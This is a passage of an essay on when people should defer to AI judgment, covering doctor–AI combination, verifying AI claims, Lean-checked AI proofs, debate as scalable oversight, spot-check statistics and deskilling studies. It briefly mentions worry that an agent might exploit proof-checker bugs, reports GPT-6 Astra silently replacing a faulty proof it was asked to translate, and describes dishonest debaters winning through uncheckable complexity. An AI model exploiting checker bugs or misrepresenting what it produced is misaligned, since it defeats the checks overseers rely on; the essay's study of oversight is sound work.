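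The difference between preempting and combining opinions matters when the doctor can check the AI's answer. If an error is 15 times as bad as having to check, checking is worthwhile at an 11% risk of error but not at 5%. A doctor who preempts puts the risk at 5% in every case, so she checks nothing. A doctor who combines her opinion with the AI's puts the risk at 11% when they disagree. She checks those 32 cases and, if the checks always work, catches 3.5 of the AI's 5 errors.

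The doctor could also suspend judgment when she and the AI disagree. Keren thinks the track-record argument fails for beliefs because it leaves out this option. An investor who doesn't decide has in effect decided not to sell, but someone who suspends judgment believes neither answer. If the doctor did this every time they disagreed, she would believe something false in 1.5 cases out of 100 rather than 5. She would also give up 28.5 true beliefs, so the policy makes sense only if she minds error much more than ignorance.

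All of this assumes that the doctor and the AI err independently. If the AI has already properly weighed everything the doctor's opinion rests on, as Constantin and Grundmann suppose an expert has, her opinion may add nothing. By Goldman's test for a second opinion, preemption gives the right confidence if she is as likely to agree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. With independent errors, she agrees with it 70% of the time when it is right and only 30% when it is wrong. So whether to preempt is partly an empirical question, which a hospital could answer by recording how often its doctors agree with the system in cases where the correct answer is later established.

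The value of her disagreement also depends on her skill. Suppose her accuracy fell to 55%, perhaps because she had stopped practising without the AI, a decline that studies of colonoscopy suggest is possible. The AI would then be right about 96% of the time when they agreed and 94% when they disagreed, so her disagreement would hardly help her decide which verdicts to check.

Preemption can also give her the wrong verdict when she is unusually well placed to judge a particular case. Suppose that in one case in ten she knows something the AI doesn't, such as a patient's recent kidney injury. In those cases she is right 99% of the time and the AI only 80%. In the rest the AI is right about 96.7% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 95%. If she overrules it only where she has the extra information, her accuracy rises to 96.9%, with more than a third fewer errors than if she always deferred.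 Grundmann's conditions permit her to do this, but she has to realise that the AI lacks the information.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argues that artificial systems can be epistemic authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts this account with others that require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments. Hauswald requires only epistemic superiority, such as being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange finds this plausible because some AI systems already give reliable advice, outperform people in particular areas, and detect patterns that no human could. Like many human experts, they are opaque to laypeople. In Lange's view, if systems without beliefs already serve as authorities, we should reject accounts that require beliefs. Bell's doubts about revising human concepts to suit AI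 apply to Hauswald's account too.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, think that even very accurate AI systems lack expertise, because expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that these systems don't have. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two together can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, other people should consider trusting the pair rather than the system alone.

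This dispute makes little difference to how confident the junior doctor should be, because the calculation used error rates and the independence of the errors, and neither figure would change if the AI understood pharmacology. Understanding could still matter indirectly if systems that lack it are more likely to fail on unfamiliar cases. Trusting the pair also assumes that people and AI systems work well together, which experiments can test.

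Lange accepts that some AI systems are authorities but rejects preemption for them. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. Lange also says that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, which can reveal the limits of a human expert. That is less true of current language models, which often express doubt, though not always in the right places. In Lange's total evidence view, an AI system's output is one reason among others. Users should normally defer to a system that has proved itself superior, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

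- the claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is closer to preemption than it sounds. Grundmann also makes exceptions for experts who go beyond their field or lack some of the evidence. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers. The junior doctor is not comparably reliable, so her disagreement alone would not meet any of the conditions, although it should lower her confidence from 95% to 89%. A thorough total evidence view would also account for that.

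The conditions are still useful because they identify cases where a system's average accuracy is probably the wrong figure to use. The minister with a twenty-year forecast needs to check only the first, since nobody has validated the system on such forecasts. A patient who forgot to mention a third medicine meets the last condition, and can follow Lange's suggestion to give the AI the missing information and ask again.

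Lange thinks this view helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for signs of error. It does give them a reason to do so, but a busy doctor can accept the view and still approve whatever the system suggests.

### How well people combine their judgment with an AI system's

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

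Because the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong, the experiment is good evidence that bad advice causes mistakes, even among experts. It doesn't show that the radiologists should have relied on the suggestions less. Someone who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong whenever the system is, but may still do much better than they would alone. To judge whether people defer too much, we also need to know how often the advice is wrong in practice and how accurate they are without it.

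*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. It also worked less well for making decisions than for creating content.

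The junior doctor's case helps explain this. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and a doctor 70%, even perfect weighing of their verdicts only matches the AI's, and every mistaken override makes the result worse. The pair can beat the AI only if the doctor can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The systems in these experiments are several generations old, so the average is a poor guide to how much current ones help. But as AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and combining human and AI judgment did worst on tasks where the AI was better.

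Access to a good AI system doesn't always help much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly chose which of them could use GPT-4. Those who could had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of the possible gain. The scores don't show whether they overruled good answers or never got them, because the researchers wrote the prompts when they tested GPT-4 alone.

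Planning how people and AI divide the work can improve results. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored the risk in each mammogram from one group. Two radiologists read each of the highest-scoring mammograms, and one read each of the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

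The trial is stronger evidence than an experiment on written cases because it randomly assigned real patients and followed them long enough to find many of the cancers that screening had missed. It shows that one way of combining radiologists and AI can improve on ordinary practice. But the AI didn't decide alone in any group, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on its judgment or would have done better by deferring to it more.

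*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared an AI system with generalist physicians, each working separately through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This is a strong reason to give the AI's diagnosis more weight than a generalist's in similar cases. But because the AI and the physicians worked separately, the comparison can't show how well physicians would use the AI's answer. The physicians also lacked the advantage of examining the patients themselves.

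A diagnostic question has many possible answers, which changes the calculation. If errors on the very hard cases were independent and two wrong diagnoses never matched, the AI and a physician would both be right whenever they agreed. When they disagreed, the AI would be right about 76% of the time, the physician about 9%, and neither about 15%. A physician who disagreed with the AI would therefore have more reason to order another test than to act on their own diagnosis. But a case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so both may be wrong more often than this.

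To find out when doctors should defer to an AI and when they should override it, researchers could record each doctor's diagnosis before showing them the AI's, then record the final decision and compare both with the patient's actual condition. They could count how often doctors switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and how often they correctly kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed. Because the AI's answer couldn't influence the doctor's first diagnosis, agreement between the two would also be better evidence that the diagnosis was right.

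## What it takes to check an AI claim

Comparing an AI system's diagnoses with patients' actual conditions works only if someone establishes those conditions without relying on the system's claims. Verifying a claim means testing it with evidence that does not depend on trusting its source. Several common precautions do not meet this standard.

Asking a chatbot to explain its answer produces more claims from the same source. These claims may help a pharmacist decide what to look up, but the answer remains unverified until someone looks it up.

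Repeating the question tests only whether the chatbot is consistent. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of drug questions wrong. Half of these errors are slips that disappear on a second try, and the other half are mistakes it makes every time. If it gives the same answer twice, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 10% to about 5% (5 cases in 95), and asking again won't reduce it further.

Formal approval shows that someone has accepted responsibility for a claim. A doctor who signs 100 AI-drafted prescriptions in an hour has 36 seconds for each, which may not be enough to notice a mistake. A signature is evidence of checking only if the signer had the time and skill to find an error and would have refused to sign after finding one.

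### Which claims people can check

People can check some claims by their outcome, such as a claim that a program will run. Other claims come with a formal proof that a computer can check. This works for the mathematician's long AI-written proof if it is in a formal language. Otherwise, experts need to read it.

The patient who asks an AI about two drugs depends on an expert, such as a pharmacist, to check the answer. The pharmacist's reference works summarise trials and case reports, so the pharmacist also relies on outcomes, though other people observed and recorded them.

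The minister's twenty-year forecast comes last, because nothing can verify its conclusion in time. Advisers may still be able to check parts of it. If the forecast says a housing subsidy will reduce homelessness over twenty years, it probably also implies something about rents next year, and it relies on present-day figures that they can look up. An error in these parts would be a good reason to distrust the forecast, but finding none would be much weaker evidence in its favour, since the most important assumptions are probably about the later years.

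### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular, Lean, has a library called Mathlib with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

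In Lean, each mathematical statement is a type, which works like a specification, and a proof is an expression that meets it. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean applies a fixed set of rules to determine what the expression proves, then compares the result with the statement. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

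A small program called the kernel makes this final check. The AI system that wrote the proof can be very unreliable without doing any harm, because the kernel checks every step. Even if 99 out of 100 of the system's proofs fail, the one that passes can still give mathematicians excellent grounds for believing the theorem.

The kernel can have bugs too. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people found very few serious ones for many years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Still, the usual advice is to run several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never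 accept a false theorem. People still have to trust the program that checked that proof, but a false theorem would now have to get past several unrelated safeguards.

### How people checked the AI proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a function called the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, because it met four criteria:

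- the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles without errors;
- the theorem it proves is that statement and not a different one;
- the proof is valid.

The first criterion was easy to meet because the statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) as part of their work for Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. For the second, dozens of people compiled the code. For the third, volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

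The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who logged many of the checks, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in a little over three. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one construction the proof used.

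Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. But anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks without Claude, so people don't have to take Claude's word for the results.

Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the argument as one that mathematicians set out in 1995, so there was little doubt about the theorem. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, to look at the 13 million lines of code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof, and that he refused to vouch for it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic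 therefore had to supply the means of checking its own claim, which is tolerable only if other people can repeat the check elsewhere.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include zero. The Lean statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as meaningful, though no proof of it will pass.

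A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone added the condition a < 0, the statement would be trivially true, because no natural number is less than zero. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might think the proof established Fermat's Last Theorem.

Buzzard says that a person who knows Lean can usually see whether a statement is right, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a 43-million-line proof of a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.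 This is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but not against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Readers who assumed the code verified the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

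The written argument for a theorem may be wrong even when the theorem is right. In September OpenAI released a proof, in both written and Lean versions, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 to formalise and verify it.

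Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that their arguments differ in places. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean estimate needs five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify the paper's argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper's argument is wrong.

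Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model wrote a correct proof instead. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was right.

A proof can be checked without anyone understanding it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument, and that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Sutherland, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), says that understanding the proof's details will take much more work. Until mathematicians do that work,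 they may be unable to teach the proof's ideas or use them elsewhere.

### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Most claims outside mathematics have no formal proof. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a way to check such claims in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one. If so, a judge could recognise a correct answer without being able to find it alone.

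In some experiments, debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, against 60% without any help. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters who had read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% after hearing from one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

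These gains are large, but the judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could give them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program also checked whether the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, so the judges did not have to take them on trust. Policy forecasts cannot be checked this way because no text settles whether they are right.

Debate seems to help less when the judge lacks ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw the same question as the debaters. Debate worked better than hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

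Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured this gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. At that gap, the weaker overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates but only about 10% of the time when looking for hidden flaws in code. The models tested are now old, but newer ones would not necessarily do better, because both judges and debaters have improved.

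A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument too complicated to check, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). Even the honest debater may have good reason to think the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is about 37%, yet a judge who inspects any one step will probably find nothing wrong. A long policy forecast could easily have this structure.

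### What spot checks establish

When nobody can check every claim, people can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of an AI system's answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share d of the errors they see. Each check then finds an error with probability pd. The chance that n checks find nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−npd) when pd is small. That chance falls to 5% when npd is about 3. So if n random checks find no error, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/(nd).

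*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes one example, a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

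If the first 100 reviews find no error, the error rate is probably below 3% if reviewers catch every error, or below 6% if they catch half. After 500 clean reviews, these bounds fall to 0.6% and 1.2%. If reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, the bound after 500 clean reviews is still 3%. Such a low catch rate is plausible, since inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did about that badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Planting known mistakes among the prescriptions would show how many the reviewers catch.

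The evidence would still be useful if reviewers found one error in 500 reviews. The 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the bound with perfect reviewers would rise from 0.6% to just under 1%.

These bounds apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the first 500. If the pilot becomes popular, it may attract people with conditions that look like acne but need different treatment. A new version of the AI system could also have a different error rate, so strictly speaking the count should start again. A low overall error rate doesn't rule out rare but serious mistakes. To show that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 is dangerous, reviewers who never miss an error would need to check about 30,000 prescriptions and find no dangerous ones.

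How quickly the weekly sample reveals a change depends on its size. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and catches half the errors in them. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the physician would have about a 40% chance each week of finding at least one error. The problem would probably come to light within two weeks, or within six if the physician checked only five prescriptions a week.

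Utah's scheme seems a sensible start, mainly because the treatments are limited and errors are unlikely to cause much harm. The same 500 reviews would be much weaker grounds for letting an AI prescribe heart medicines.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check that would catch any error is worthwhile when the probability of an error, q, times the loss it would cause, L, is greater than the cost of checking, c. If the check would catch an error only with probability d, then q × d × L must be greater than c.

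The junior doctor who disagrees with an AI system faces an 11% risk of error, and an error would cause a loss 15 times the cost of checking. A perfect check therefore has an expected benefit of about 1.65 times its cost. If she would catch only half the errors, the benefit falls to about 0.8 times the cost, and checking is no longer worthwhile. So losing skill can make it rational for her to stop checking, even though the AI is no more reliable than before.

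For the minister, L may be enormous, but d is close to zero for the forecast's conclusion, so paying for more reviews of it is probably a waste. The minister would do better to check the assumptions that experts can judge, or to reduce L by choosing a policy that the government can reverse later.

The calculation also leaves out the benefit to other people. The physician who reviews the 437th acne prescription will probably find nothing wrong, and the review may not be worth the effort for that patient alone. But it adds to the evidence that lets thousands of later patients rely on the system. If everyone checked only when the benefit to themselves justified it, there might be too little evidence for anyone to know whether skipping the check was safe.

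### Why justified deference may depend on someone's skill

These points can be put together into an argument that justified deference to AI depends on someone's ability to check it:

1. Deference to an AI system on a kind of question is justified only if someone has good evidence that the system is reliable on that kind of question.
2. This evidence must come, at some point, from comparing the system's answers with something other than the word of AI systems.
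3. On many kinds of question, only people with skill in the subject can make that comparison well.
4. The comparison has to be repeated, because the systems, the questions and the world change.
5. So on those kinds of question, deference stays justified only while some people keep the skill to check.

The first premise follows from the view that we need positive reasons to trust machines but not to trust people. An anti-reductionist who extends the presumption of trust to AI will reject the premise. It doesn't require each patient to test a chatbot, because other people's tests can be enough.

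The second premise rules out a circle in which AI systems are checked only against one another. The fourth seems clearly true of current AI systems, which developers replace every few months. It would be less plausible for a system that never changed and that people used only for a stable task, such as sorting a fixed set of images. The third premise is the most open to dispute, because people might do without skilled checkers in two ways.

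One way to check an AI's claims is to look at outcomes. People can see whether it rained without knowing how to forecast the weather, and a system that has predicted rain correctly for years has earned some trust. Similarly, a health service could count how many patients recover after following an AI's advice, even if no doctor could judge the advice.

This objection is right about many claims, so checking a task does not always require the skill to do it. A society could perhaps forget how to forecast the weather and still know whether to trust the forecasts. But measuring outcomes often takes skill too. Suppose a side effect normally affects 1% of patients, and a drug combination doubles that to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and clinicians would have to recognise the side effect. In the Swedish breast screening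 trial, people likewise had to diagnose the cancers that screening had missed.

Outcomes also come too late for the minister, and for anyone worried about a rare disaster. A system that has caused no disaster so far may not yet have met the conditions under which it would. Looking for those conditions in advance requires people who know what could go wrong. So the objection shows that skilled checkers are needed in fewer subjects, but some of those subjects have very high stakes.

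The other way to do without skilled checkers is to have AI systems check one another. They are quick and cheap, and on many subjects their knowledge already exceeds that of the people who would otherwise do the checking. Marchal and colleagues note that developers now give language models written marking criteria and use them to grade other models in training, on tasks where no program can verify the answer. They also warn that human review of AI systems' work could become obsolete.

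The Riemann proof shows that AI can help with checking without making the evidence circular. An AI system helped write the proof and another AI tool helped run the checks, but the evidence came from fixed programs that anyone could run, and people had vetted the statement before the proof existed. If Claude had only read the 17 million lines and reported that they looked right, mathematicians would have had much less reason to believe the result.

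On subjects where no program can check a claim, one AI system's approval of another's answer is still testimony. It may be good testimony, but models tend to share errors, and nobody can measure how many they share without knowing some of the right answers. Having AI systems debate doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to find out whether the judges picked the right side.

AI checkers can, however, let a few skilled people oversee far more answers than they could review themselves. Suppose an AI checker approves a million answers. Experts who catch half of the errors they see then review a random 3,000 of those answers and find no errors. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of the approved answers are wrong. They would need about the same number of reviews if the checker had approved a billion answers. The second objection therefore refutes the idea that deference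 requires many skilled people, but not the conclusion that it requires some. Those people also have to be good at finding errors. If they caught only a tenth of them, they would need to review 15,000 answers without finding an error to reach the same conclusion.

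## What studies show about loss of skill

If justified deference to AI depends on people who can find its errors, it matters whether using AI makes people worse at finding them. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most have measured a related skill, how well people do a task alone after working or learning with AI.

### Four explanations for a bad result

Suppose a hospital gives its junior doctors an AI system, and two years later they do badly on a test about drug interactions. There are at least four possible explanations:

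- They once knew the subject but have lost that knowledge through disuse, which is deskilling.
- They never learned it, because the AI answered their questions during training, which is never-skilling.
- They still know it, but they have got used to the AI and make less effort without it.
- They took the test with the AI's help and accepted its wrong answers, though they would have done better alone.

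A single test can't tell these apart. The hospital would have to test the doctors with and without the tool to find out whether they use it badly. It would need their scores from before it introduced the AI to separate deskilling from never-skilling. It could measure effort by rewarding correct answers and seeing whether the scores recover. It would also need a randomly chosen comparison group that kept working without AI, because patients, staff and training can all change in two years. None of the studies below has all of these features.

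The explanations also differ in how serious they are, because a doctor who isn't trying can start today, while one who never learned pharmacology may need years to learn it.

### The colonoscopy dispute

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

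Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

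The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result can't be due to never-skilling, which means failing to learn a skill in the first place. The AI was off during the examinations, so the doctors couldn't have been following bad advice from it. The remaining explanations are deskilling, lower effort, or something else that changed that winter.

Patients examined after the AI arrived included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

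Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, within weeks of the AI's introduction. The centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. This is probably the study's most serious problem, because either a different mix of patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate.

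Another of the study's results fits this explanation. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already dropped. But the figure would also be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

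Only nineteen doctors took part, and five of them accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall fall. These five were the women, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups that start unusually high tend to drop back towards the average by chance, and the two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on AI and human skill, lists several published objections. One is that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the detection rate fell by about 21%, though the first result is less certain statistically. The number of advanced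 adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay the same, but doctors find so few of them that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

Another objection is that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurried would have missed adenomas even if they were as skilled as ever. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This describes lower effort, although the paper's title refers to deskilling. Lower effort is also a more plausible explanation than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience losing the ability to spot adenomas in three months.

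Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

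| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than at the start, mainly because the doctors who already found more polyps did most of the examinations in the last phase. The difference almost disappears once the analysis allows for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

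This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI also made no difference to these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may not have relied on it much, which would make them unlikely to lose skill. The trial had no comparison group either. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average more than a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

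Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the doctors were tested, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. So using AI may make doctors less attentive when it is off, and this effect may wear off once they stop using it altogether. That would explain why the studies' results differ, and it fits lower effort better than loss of skill. But the Polish result may also have had nothing to do with AI.

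A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors can improve for many other reasons in three years.

### What people learn when AI does the work

Experiments on learning can avoid many of these problems because the researchers decide at random who gets AI.

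Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some participants practised with an AI assistant, GPT-5, beside the problems. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

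*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also used fractions, but its assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

In all of these experiments, people practiced and were tested in the same session. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, which show how large it is compared with the ordinary differences between people.

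| Task | People analysed | Test score after practice without AI | Test score after practice with AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming with Trio | 52 | 67% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Fractions, Liu's first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, Liu's second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Fractions, full answers only on request | 283 | 65% | 62% | 0.09 |

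The programming scores come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So they learned less without clearly saving any time, though the study used GPT-4o, and a newer assistant would probably have saved them more.

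Liu's first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, because weak participants could get correct answers from the AI. The people left in the group without AI were therefore stronger than those in the AI group by the time of the test. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a separate test at the start, and the gap shrank by more than half.

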